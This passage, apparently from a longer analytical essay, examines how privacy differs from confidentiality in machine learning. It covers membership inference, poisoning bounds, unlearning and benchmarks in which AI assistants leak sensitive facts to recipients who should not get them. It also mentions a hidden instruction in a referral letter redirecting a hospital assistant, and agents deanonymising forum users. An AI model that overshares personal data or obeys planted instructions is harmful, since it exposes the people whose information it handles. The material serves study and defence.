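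Here $v$ is the change and $r$ is the largest change the defence covers. The aim is a model whose answer stays the same in a small region around any input. But the program can only enforce this around the training records, because those are the only records it has.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested how this affects membership inference. They trained image classifiers with six defences on three datasets: photographs of faces, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. All six defences made membership inference more accurate. Three of them train on altered images, as in the formula above, and the other three calculate a guaranteed worst case for each image and train against that.

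The table shows the effect of one widely used form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The altered images contain changes that the researchers calculated to mislead the model.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy on new images | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Accuracy on altered training images | 0% | 96.08% |
| Accuracy on altered new images | 0% | 46.61% |
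| Accuracy of the best membership inference attack | 57.43% | 75.67% |
| Attacker's advantage | 14.86 points | 51.34 points |

The defence works, since the ordinary model got every altered image wrong. But it works about twice as often on training images as on new ones, and an attacker can exploit this difference to guess whether an image was in the training data. Song and colleagues alter the image and guess that it was if the model stays confident in the right answer.

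Yeom and colleagues' simple rule, which guesses "member" whenever the model is right, does nearly as well. Its advantage is 49.47 points on altered images but only 12.74 on unaltered ones. Most of the leak therefore comes from the model's robustness, because the model is robust mainly around the images it trained on. In the hospital, a clinician could change small details of the neighbour's record and see whether the score stays steady.

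Compared with ordinary training, the worst defence multiplied the attacker's advantage by about 4.5 on the face dataset, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on the clothing dataset. The face models were trained on only 1,900 images of 38 people. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that made each attack most accurate, so their figures are roughly the best an attacker could do with these methods.

### How well the result has held up

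Song and colleagues measured average accuracy, which is a poor indicator of whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the comparison in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, using the likelihood-ratio attack and four forms of adversarial training.

They first checked which attacks find the people most at risk. They used scores that other researchers had calculated for each image in a standard dataset by training 4,000 models. A high score means a model is much more likely to classify an image correctly if that image was in its training data. Older attacks, including the confidence threshold that Song and colleagues used, were worse at detecting high-scoring images than low-scoring ones. The likelihood-ratio attack detected the high-scoring images best, as a good measure of risk should.

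With this better attack, adversarial training still caused more leakage than ordinary training. But among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not leak more than the less robust ones. This weakens the idea that each gain in robustness reduces privacy, so a stronger version of adversarial training wouldn't necessarily cause more leakage.

Li and colleagues also found that leakage depends much less on the gap between training and test accuracy than earlier studies had suggested. Song and colleagues had based their explanation partly on that gap and partly on the idea that adversarial training increases the influence of each training record. The second part fits the newer results better.

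The size of the effect is less certain. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* concludes that researchers have overstated the likelihood-ratio attack's power. When developers take standard precautions against overfitting, or start from a pretrained model, a substantially smaller share of the records the attack flags as training data really are training data, and the model loses no accuracy. The gap between robust and ordinary models may therefore be smaller when the models are carefully trained, but this would need a direct test.

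### A wider pattern of side effects

*Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys the known side effects of defences for security, privacy and fairness. The table shows the cases most relevant here.

| Defence | Intended to prevent | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adversarial examples | Easier membership inference and reconstruction of training data |
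| Removing outliers from the training data | Poisoning | Probably easier membership inference on the records that remain |
| Noisy training | Leaks of training data | Often easier adversarial examples, though results conflict |
| Watermarking, which plants records that the owner can later test for | Model theft | Probably easier attacks on training data, though nobody had tested this directly |

Removing outliers can protect the people removed while exposing others. The network might delete a patient with a rare combination of illnesses because her record looks like poisoned data. This protects her, but the model then memorises some of the other patients more strongly, which makes their records easier to detect. Privacy risk depends partly on who else is in the data, so deleting the most exposed people does not make the rest safe.

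Noisy training tends to place training records closer to the boundary between one answer and another, so a smaller change to a record can change the model's answer. It can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks use the model's gradients to calculate which change to make, and noisy training can make those gradients useless to the attacker, but attacks that do not need gradients still work. Duddu and colleagues cite another study in which the right training settings made a private model more robust, so privacy and robustness need not conflict.

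Methods for detecting stolen models can work against privacy. Dataset inference, for example, relies on the fact that a copied model still treats the original owner's training data differently from other data, which the owner can use to show that a competitor's model is a copy. But membership inference exploits the same kind of difference. A hospital network might therefore want the model to retain a faint trace of its patients' data to protect its property, while the patients would prefer no trace at all. The conflict is only partial, because dataset inference tests a whole collection of records and doesn't identify individuals. Still, confidentiality of the model and privacy of the people in the data can conflict, which gives a security team some reason to list them separately.

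Duddu and colleagues trace most of these side effects to overfitting and memorisation. They predict a side effect by looking for a factor that both the defence and the attack involve. For example, adversarial training increases the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and its behaviour on other records. Membership inference works better when that difference is larger, so they predict that adversarial training helps the attack. If a defence reduces a factor that helps an attack, they predict that the attack will work less well. When several factors lead to conflicting predictions, a researcher has to judge which factor dominates.

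The researchers say that this method agrees with most published results, and that their own experiments confirmed two new predictions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they took the factors from the same research they used to check the predictions, and their rule about dominant factors lets them explain a mismatch after seeing the result. The two new predictions are a fairer test, but the researchers chose them because they already had the necessary software.

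Ordinary software also has hidden interactions. Compressing a message before encrypting it saves bandwidth, but it also lets an attacker who can add text to the message learn about its contents from the encrypted size. Engineers can usually work out why such a leak occurs and separate the parts that cause it. But a model's accuracy, its robustness and the traces it retains of patients in its training data all depend on the same parameters, so a developer who changes the training to improve one has to measure the effect on the others.

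In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) reviewed 11 software libraries for testing models and found none that could measure a defence's effect on unrelated risks. They built a library that covers security, privacy and fairness, and extended it from image and table data to a language model with 3 billion parameters. They write that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated these side effects, and that most work in the area uses outdated image-classification tests. The evidence that defences conflict is therefore good for small image classifiers but limited for the language models most organisations now use.

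### One record's influence

Membership inference and poisoning both depend on how much a single record can change a model. If a record barely affects the model, an attacker can't detect whether it was in the training data, and can't do much harm by adding a false one. Differential privacy directly limits this influence, so it should help against both attacks.

For poisoning, the arithmetic is the same as for a patient with several records. If $D_k$ is the network's clean data $D_0$ plus $k$ false reports, then, ignoring $\delta$,

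$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that would wrongly send a particular patient home. Suppose training on clean data has a 1 per cent chance of producing such a model. The table shows how far false reports could raise that chance under a strict privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| False reports | Largest factor | Highest the 1% chance can rise |
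|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | about 22,000 | over 99.99% |

Under the guarantee, ten false reports can do little damage, but there is almost no limit on what a hundred could do. The protection runs out faster if the clinic edits existing records, because each edit counts as one removal and one addition. The allowance $\delta$ also grows, by a factor of about 16 for ten false reports and about 209,000 for a hundred. With a hundred, an allowance of one in a million becomes about 21 per cent.

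Larger budgets give almost no protection. VaultGemma's budget is 2 for each sequence of text, so five poisoned sequences are enough to reach the factor of 22,000. Anyone who can publish a few web pages could supply that many.

Poisoning does not weaken differential privacy's guarantee to the neighbour, because the guarantee covers every possible dataset, including one that contains a hundred false reports. Adding or removing the neighbour's record still changes the poisoned dataset by only one record. So at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no membership inference attack can find more than 0.11 per cent of members, however much poison the attacker adds. The attack in *Truth Serum* found 59 per cent of its targets in models without this protection.

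A strict privacy budget caps each record's influence on the model, which gives patients a firm guarantee against leaks caused by poisoning. The model's users get a much weaker guarantee, because the cap protects accuracy against only a handful of false records.

Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding defence, which caps the loss on any one example during training. A moderate cap made their targeted attack much less effective, but did nothing against an attacker who supplied half of the data. A very tight cap brought ordinary membership inference close to chance and reduced the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent, but poisoning still tripled the attack's success. Unlike noisy training, capping the loss has no proven privacy guarantee, and these results show why such a guarantee matters.

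The guarantee is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a hundred false reports would succeed. Experiments have not settled how well noisy training resists poisoning in practice. Duddu and colleagues cite early studies that credited it with real protection, and a later one that attributed the improvement to the choice of training settings.

### From robust statistics to private statistics

Statisticians worked on the problem of bad records long before anyone defined differential privacy. Suppose five patients stayed in hospital for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 days. The mean is 3.4 days and the median is 3. If a clerk types 500 instead of 5, the mean jumps to 102.4 days but the median stays at 3. The median is robust, meaning a few bad records can't move it far. It also seems well suited to protecting privacy, since most patients have little effect on it.

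Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, turned this observation into a method. They could not just publish the median, because one record can occasionally change it a great deal. If half of the patients stayed for one day and the other half for thirty, a single extra patient can move the median from one to thirty. Their method first runs a noisy test of whether the data are far from any such case. If the data pass, it publishes the statistic with a little noise, and otherwise it gives no answer. Patients get the privacy guarantee whatever the data look like, apart from a small allowance $\delta$, but whether the network gets a useful answer depends on the data.

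Two later works made the connection much tighter: *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023). Both convert robust methods into private ones. The basic idea is to give each possible answer $t$ a score $d(t)$, the smallest number of records that one would have to change for the robust method to return $t$. The program then picks an answer at random, with

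$$\Pr[t] \propto e^{-\varepsilon\, d(t)/2}$$

Changing one record can change any answer's score by at most 1, so the answer's weight changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. An answer's probability is its weight divided by the total of all the weights, and that total also changes by at most this factor. The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as differential privacy requires.

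With 1,000 patients and typical stays of about three days, raising the median to 300 days would require changing about 500 records. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this answer has a relative weight of about $e^{-250}$, so the program will practically never return it. Robustness therefore makes the private answer accurate, because absurd answers need many changes and get tiny weights. The network must also set a maximum length of stay in advance. Otherwise, infinitely many absurd answers would be possible, and their combined weight could be large.

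Privacy can also limit poisoning. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten bad records can multiply the chance of a bad answer by at most 2.7. More generally, a private method can tolerate roughly $1/\varepsilon$ bad records, which multiply that chance by at most about $e$. For problems with only a few unknown numbers, privacy and resistance to poisoning are almost the same requirement. Asi and colleagues prove that, for these problems, the best accuracy under a budget of $\varepsilon$ is essentially the same as the best accuracy against about $1/\varepsilon$ corrupted records.

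Hopkins and colleagues extend the approach to problems with many unknown numbers, such as estimating the averages of many measurements and how they vary together. If the data follow a bell curve, their method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In general, though, the conversion may be far too slow to be practical, because the program must compute how many records would have to change to reach each possible answer.

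These results rely on assumptions that a neural network doesn't meet. They concern estimates of well-defined quantities, such as a mean, from data that mostly come from a well-behaved distribution. They also need a robust method to start from. For a model with billions of parameters, nobody can calculate how many training records would have to change to produce a given set of parameters. Noisy training gives such a model a privacy guarantee without that calculation, but the theorems don't show that the model is as accurate as possible or that every defence against poisoning also protects privacy. Removing outliers, for example, defends against poisoning but may expose other patients.

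The connection also exists outside machine learning. A payroll department that publishes the average salary has the same problem, because one false salary can distort the average and the average can reveal information about one real salary. Software that prints each employee's payslip does not have this problem, because a false entry in one employee's record has no effect on the others. Machine learning is unusual mainly in how many records it combines and how many numbers it derives from them.

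Limiting the influence of training records also leaves out several attacks. It gives no guarantee against adversarial examples, which change the input to a finished model. A hidden instruction in a referral letter could also make the hospital's assistant send a patient's file to a stranger, even if the assistant never trained on that file.

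## Can privacy be violated when confidentiality holds?

A case can show that privacy differs from confidentiality if everyone who obtains the information has permission to have it, but the person it concerns still has good reason to complain. A hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant send a patient's file to a stranger can't show this, because it breaches both. Four kinds of case might qualify: drawing conclusions from text that people published themselves, using data for a new purpose, failing to delete data, and passing a true fact to the wrong recipient.

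### What makes a flow of information inappropriate

Researchers who test AI systems for such failures usually rely on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists the five features of an information flow that the theory considers: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "with consent".

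A simple access policy considers only who receives what. Write $P(r, d) = 1$ if recipient $r$ may have item $d$. Contextual integrity needs a rule with more inputs:

$$N(\text{sender}, \text{subject}, \text{recipient}, \text{type}, \text{principle})$$

Suppose a doctor treats a nurse who works on her ward. The doctor may read the nurse's medical history to treat her, but not to decide whether to promote her. A confidentiality policy based only on who reads which data gives the same answer in both cases, while a privacy norm that also depends on purpose can give different ones.

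Mireshghallah and Li admit that the theory remains difficult to put into practice. It is harder to apply than an access policy, partly because norms are mostly unwritten. People also disagree about them, and a new setting such as a chatbot may not have settled norms yet. An access log records whether the doctor opened the file, but not whether she had an appropriate reason.

### Inference from published text

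People reveal a good deal about themselves in ordinary online comments, and *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of it language models could work out. The researchers hand-labelled 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, for eight personal attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, then asked nine models to guess the attributes from the comments alone.

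GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5 per cent of the labels and a correct answer among its first three guesses for 95.2 per cent. It did better on location (86.2 per cent) than on income (62.5 per cent). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection, and GPT-4 places the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

Human readers made the answer key, and they could also use search engines and see which forums the comments came from. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong about some of the writers. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers did.

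Removing identifying details gave only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and numbers, and GPT-4 still got about 55 per cent of locations right. When the writer had more or less stated the attribute, the tool cut accuracy from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent. When the attribute took some reasoning to work out, accuracy fell only from 77.9 to 64.2 per cent.

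Newer systems can use a person's attributes to find their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly and gave the wrong name for 25, at one to four dollars per profile.

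These users had never hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of those names to be correct but could not fully verify them.

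None of these experiments required access to secret information. The people harmed are writers who relied on the difficulty of piecing their comments together to protect their privacy. The norms of a commuting forum allow members to read a complaint about traffic, but the writer did not agree to a stalker combining it with years of other comments to find their home.

One can object that the writers chose to publish, and that people have always drawn conclusions from what others say. Both research teams accept that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but say that doing so now costs less. Confidentiality therefore very clearly holds in cases of inference, but whether privacy fails is more debatable. Knowing that a stranger lives in Melbourne is usually harmless, so the complaint depends largely on what someone does with the profile.

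### Use for a new purpose

d'Aliberti and colleagues list, as a threat to AI systems, that a model trained on private data may serve purposes that the people who provided the data did not intend. Suppose the hospital network's data team, which already has permission to read every patient's record, uses the records to train a model that predicts who will be slow to pay. No new person sees a record, and the archive is as secure as before. But the patients described their drinking and their debts to get treatment, and some may be less frank next time. Only the transmission principle has changed.

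Chatbot companies have made similar changes. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic used to train its models on consumers' chats only if users explicitly submitted them. In September 2025 it gave users until the end of the month to opt out of training, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who did not. OpenAI also trains on consumers' chats by default, and if a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, it may still train on the whole conversation.

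These companies already held the chats, so confidentiality is not at issue. Whether they violated privacy depends on whether a notice and a setting amount to consent. Mireshghallah and Li call such interfaces deceptive. Anthropic's defenders could answer that its users had a choice and a deadline for making it. The thumbs-up rule is harder to defend, because someone who rates one answer has little reason to think they are donating everything they typed before it.

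Privacy can fail even when the data are public. X opted its users into letting its chatbot, Grok, train on their public posts. Mireshghallah and Li report that the EU made X delete data it had processed between May and August 2024, but only for European users. They add that X cannot remove posts from a model already trained on them.

### Failure to delete

A patient who asks the network to erase her record has the same problem. The network can delete the record from its database, but her data have already influenced the model's parameters. If $A(D)$ is the model trained on all the records and $x$ is hers, deleting $x$ from the database leaves $A(D)$ unchanged. She wants a model like $A(D \setminus x)$, trained without her record.

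Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) divide the methods into exact and approximate ones. Exact unlearning means retraining without the record, which takes a lot of computation but leaves no trace of the record. Splitting the data before training reduces the computation. For example, a hospital network could divide 1,000 patients into ten groups, train a small model on each and combine the models' answers. Deleting a patient's record would then require retraining only one of the ten models, although each would have fewer patients to learn from.

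Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters instead. One standard for it, certified removal, requires an unlearning procedure $U$ to satisfy

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[U(A(D), D, x) \in T]}{\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in T]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every set $T$ of possible models. This has the same form as differential privacy. Ignoring the allowance $\delta$, a network that trained with a budget of $\varepsilon$ already meets the standard for one patient without doing anything. But the bound loosens with each deletion, just as it does with each false report, so the network would eventually have to retrain.

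In 2025 and 2026, exact unlearning is realistic for a model as small as the hospital's, but retraining a large language model for every request is far too expensive. Approximate methods for language models generally come without a guarantee, and fine-tuning or compressing a model afterwards can bring back text that seemed to be gone. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, suggests that understanding memorisation better might make better unlearning possible. It also reports that even small models indirectly revealed the personas in their training chats, so removing one sentence may not remove what a model learned about the person.

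Zhang and colleagues read the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation as requiring developers to remove the data and retrain the model. The article covers personal data and has exceptions, so it less clearly applies to a model's parameters. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2025 European paper arguing that a language model can itself count as personal data if someone is reasonably likely to identify people by extracting information from it.

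Confidentiality can hold throughout, because the patient's complaint doesn't require anyone to extract her record. Her complaint is that the network still uses what it learned from her after she withdrew her permission. How much this matters depends on how much of her data remains in the model. The complaint is almost symbolic for the patient with the broken wrist, whose record barely changed the parameters, but more serious for the patient with the rare combination of illnesses.

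Ordinary data storage is a simpler example. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations and API data, including deleted chats, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. Mireshghallah and Li point out that the order affected huge numbers of people uninvolved in the lawsuit, while business customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt. That autumn, the court ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats.

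OpenAI could have obeyed the court's order to preserve deleted chats without showing any of them to anyone unauthorised. Its users still lost something, because they had deleted the chats so that no copy would exist. It is less clear that anyone wronged them, because OpenAI contested the order and a court's power to preserve evidence is a long-standing norm. But the order illustrates why deletion protects users better than a promise of secrecy, since a company may have to hand over any data it has kept, whatever it promised.

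### A true fact for the wrong recipient

An assistant that uses a user's files to write messages can include information it shouldn't, even if nobody has planted an instruction in the files. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruiter who asks an assistant to send a hiring manager an update about a job applicant. The assistant finds a sensitive background check among the recruiter's documents and includes details from it in the message. The recruiter has access to the document and the details are true, but the manager does not need them.

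Guo and colleagues built 936 such tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and Slack. For each task, they listed the facts the assistant could use and the facts that particular people should not receive. To decide which disclosures were inappropriate, they had a language model answer as three people with different attitudes to privacy, kept only the facts on which all three agreed, and checked the result against privacy laws. They did not show the assistants these lists.

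The table gives results for five of the 12 assistants. An assistant is a model plus a framework, the software that lets the model use other applications. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have received it.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaks in one run | Leaks in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
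| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Grok 4.6, Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These are stress tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how often assistants leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another assistant had already leaked, and worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. The comparisons between assistants are more informative. All five completed nearly every task, so the large differences in leakage are not due to some of them failing to do the work.

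On average, the 12 assistants leaked 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences that they should have withheld, but only 17.1 per cent of the credit-card details. They seem to withhold information based more on how secret it looks in general than on who would receive it.

Two other benchmarks found similar results. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models on 117 scenarios, also chosen to provoke leaks, and 12 of the models leaked in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 per cent. In *CI-Work* (2026), which covers office tasks, the models broke the norms in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases. They leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more within the company than outside it, so a company that guards only against outsiders would miss most of these leaks.

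### Goals for privacy engineers

Contextual integrity can identify a bad flow of information, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to build. In 2015, Marit Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Martin Rost set out three privacy goals to stand beside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022), in *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*, summarise them as follows:

- Unlinkability means keeping personal data separate, so that nobody can link them to data from another domain.
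- Transparency means describing the collection and use of data clearly enough that people can understand and reconstruct what happened.
- Intervenability means that people can act on the data an organisation holds about them, for example by having them corrected or erased.

Confidentiality doesn't guarantee unlinkability, transparency or intervenability, because an organisation can keep data secret while linking them, hiding what it does with them and refusing to erase them. Linking a forum account to a LinkedIn profile violates unlinkability, and so does an assistant that carries a background check into a routine update. A company that treats a thumbs up as permission to use a whole conversation fails on transparency if the user doesn't know. A patient who can't get her record removed from a model lacks intervenability.

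The goals don't cover everything that contextual integrity does. A hospital network that openly announced it was selling risk scores to employers would be transparent, but the sale would still be wrong. The goals can also conflict with one another. A detailed log of everyone who used a patient's record helps her see what happened to it, but the log is also more data about her.

Iwaya and colleagues interviewed 30 software practitioners in nine countries and found that encryption, which mainly protects confidentiality, was very common, while other privacy protections were less common. The sample is too small to show what the whole industry does, but the finding fits the idea that engineers deal first with the part of privacy that overlaps with security.

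### Has research concentrated on the wrong failures?

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have made a similar mistake. They used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 48 per cent concerned leaks of training data, and about 44 per cent the exposure of users' chats. Only 5.8 per cent dealt with inferring personal attributes, 2.0 per cent with leaks through assistants and other flows of context, and 0.2 per cent with gathering scattered public facts about someone. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that the field pays too much attention to memorisation.

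The count supports part of this conclusion, since inference and careless assistants do receive little attention at these conferences. But the often-quoted total of 92 per cent includes much work on encryption and on training without collecting data centrally, which has little to do with memorisation. The training-data group also includes machine unlearning, so research on failure to delete counts towards the supposed excess. A paper count also can't show which failures do the most harm.

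Mireshghallah and Li also argue that verbatim memorisation of text from a model's first, general round of training is an overrated threat, especially when the text appears only a few times. They accept that fine-tuning carries a real risk, because developers repeat a small dataset many times and often use people's private data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters therefore has good reason to worry about memorisation, even if Mireshghallah and Li are right about the field as a whole.

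### Confidentiality failures with no privacy failure

A breach of confidentiality can also leave privacy intact. Suppose a thief copies the parameters of a model that predicts when the hospital's boilers will break down, trained only on temperature readings. The theft exposes a valuable secret but no private information about patients or employees. Likewise, d'Aliberti and colleagues treat discovering a proprietary model's characteristics as a separate problem from discovering facts about its training data.

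Stealing a hospital network's readmission model breaches confidentiality. It may also violate privacy by letting the thief identify patients, unless the network trained the model with a strict privacy budget.

A leaked system prompt usually harms only the company that wrote it. The prompt for the hospital's assistant might contain the prices the network has negotiated with its suppliers, which competitors would like to see. The leak would become a privacy matter if the prompt also contained a doctor's home number.

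Privacy in any of its ordinary senses therefore can't replace confidentiality on a list of security properties, because the list would then not cover the boiler model or the suppliers' prices. The NIST taxonomy avoids this gap only by using "privacy" for secrets that concern no person.

### Do these cases only show a badly written access policy?

A defender of the triad can say that the fault in all four cases lies in the hospital's policy, not in the concept of confidentiality. If the policy had specified who may have which facts, and for what purpose, each failure would count as unauthorised.

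This works well for the careless assistant. Guo and colleagues' lists of who should not receive which facts are effectively access policies, and the assistants might have leaked less if they had been given these lists. Organisations have long set permissions separately for each recipient. Access control is therefore not much weakened by Goel and Gurevych's argument that a binary model of secrecy can't distinguish sharing with the family from sharing with a colleague. Goel and Gurevych also found that three lightweight interventions each cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points, which suggests that much of the problem can be fixed.

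Inference limits what such a policy can achieve. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had assistants handle routine requests, such as booking a hotel, for users whose stored history pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model played the recipient and guessed the sensitive fact from the reply. For example, a reply that asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies may reveal that the guest has diabetes without naming it.

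Huang and colleagues then added an instruction to protect privacy. The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the fact and how often the recipient could infer it in three guesses. The inference figures exclude lucky guesses, which the researchers estimated from replies written without the sensitive history.

| Model | Fact named, ordinary prompt | Fact inferred, ordinary prompt | Fact named, privacy prompt | Fact inferred, privacy prompt |
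|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

Under the privacy prompt, these assistants almost never named the fact, but the recipient could often work it out. Hardly any responses would have broken a rule against disclosing diabetes. The defender can ask for a better rule, and Huang and colleagues describe discreet alternatives, such as asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. But no list of forbidden facts would be enough, because the rule would have to cover whatever a recipient might infer.

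In the change-of-purpose case, the objection succeeds only if confidentiality is defined broadly. If confidentiality is about who obtains information, the data team that predicts late payment has not breached it, since the team may read the records. d'Aliberti and colleagues use a broader definition that includes unauthorised use of information an organisation already holds. Under that definition, the new model would be a breach if the policy allowed the records to be used only for treatment. However, the network writes the policy and can authorise the new purpose whenever it likes. The defender can call that policy badly written only by appealing to a standard outside it, such as what patients could reasonably expect when they gave their histories.

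The objection is weaker when the problem is a failure to delete data. An access policy can bar everyone from reading the patient's old record, but she asked the network to destroy the record and stop using it. The objection fails completely for the Reddit writers, because they posted their comments publicly and the facts the models inferred may not have been in any database that an access policy could protect.

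## Is privacy already part of confidentiality?

The case of the Reddit writers is unusual because nobody had to learn anything secret. In most of the leaks that machine learning researchers study, someone learns something without permission. A defender of the triad can argue that confidentiality has always covered such leaks, citing US law, decades of database research and a recent formal model.

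### The legal definition

Federal law defines confidentiality at 44 U.S.C. 3552, in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, as upholding authorised limits on who may see information or pass it on, "including means for protecting personal privacy" and proprietary information. Congress adopted this wording in 2002, and the section's predecessor, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), has the same clause. If a federal hospital's model reveals who was on an addiction ward, the hospital has arguably failed to protect confidentiality in the legal sense, and nobody needs another property to describe the failure.

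Some researchers go further than the law. In *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) write that "Privacy equates to maintaining confidentiality". But earlier in the survey they explain that privacy in AI policy documents includes people's control over the use of their data and a right to restrict processing, and they assign this mainly to safety and security. Their definition of security omits those rights, and they place a related one, the right to be forgotten, under auditability, their term for methods that let outsiders check a model. They can equate privacy with confidentiality only because they have moved part of privacy elsewhere.

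The statute has a similar gap. The word "including" makes protecting privacy one part of restricting access and disclosure, so a right to erasure doesn't obviously fit. The law defines information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", and a hospital that trains a late-payment model on treatment records may be making unauthorised use of them. But none of the three properties it then lists limits what an authorised person may do with information. Roy and colleagues quote the federal definition of confidentiality, then write that "there is more to achieving privacy than secrecy".

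The legal definition of confidentiality also names privacy as a goal without supplying a test for it. An agency can test an access restriction by logging in as someone without permission and trying to open a file. The privacy clause doesn't specify what to try against a model that answers every query correctly, or how much its answers may reveal. Someone who thinks confidentiality already covers privacy can reply that it is normal for a definition to leave out the tests. The same law puts nonrepudiation (preventing someone from denying an action they took) under integrity, and engineers developed separate methods for it, such as digital signatures, without asking for a new security property. If they could do the same for privacy, the lack of a test would not be a reason to add a fourth pillar.

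### Secrets in permitted answers

Security researchers had begun to write such tests by the 1970s. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning (1979) divided the subject into four kinds of control: access controls, flow controls (which limit where information may go), cryptography and inference controls. Inference controls are for databases whose users may ask for totals and averages but may not see individual records. These users were in much the same position as the clinicians who can query the hospital's model.

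An obvious safeguard is to refuse any query that matches very few people. The system must also refuse queries that match nearly everyone, since a user could subtract the answer from the overall total. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how easily a user can get around both rules.

In their example, a college database covers 12 people and answers only queries that match between 2 and 10 of them. A snooper knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. The system refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, because there is only one. So the snooper asks two permitted questions and subtracts one answer from the other to get Dodd's salary.

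| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference (Dodd) | 1 | $15,000 |

The second query is the tracker. The snooper had to design it around Dodd, but a general tracker works for every forbidden query in the database. Let $C$ be the group the system won't answer about, $T$ a group of middling size, and $\bar{T}$ everyone outside $T$. If $q$ is the total salary of a group, then

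$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - \big(q(T) + q(\bar{T})\big)$$

The first two groups together count each member of $C$ twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the whole payroll leaves the total for $C$. With the seven men as $T$, the calculation is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, which again gives Dodd's $15,000. Every query in this calculation matches between five and eight people.

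Denning and her co-authors concluded that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. Stricter size limits would make the database useless for statistics without securing the records.

The following year, Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, wrote that access controls, authentication, flow controls and encryption all fail to deal with inference. She proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the matching records. If the system includes each record with probability $p$ and $n$ records match, the typical relative error in a reported frequency is

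$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

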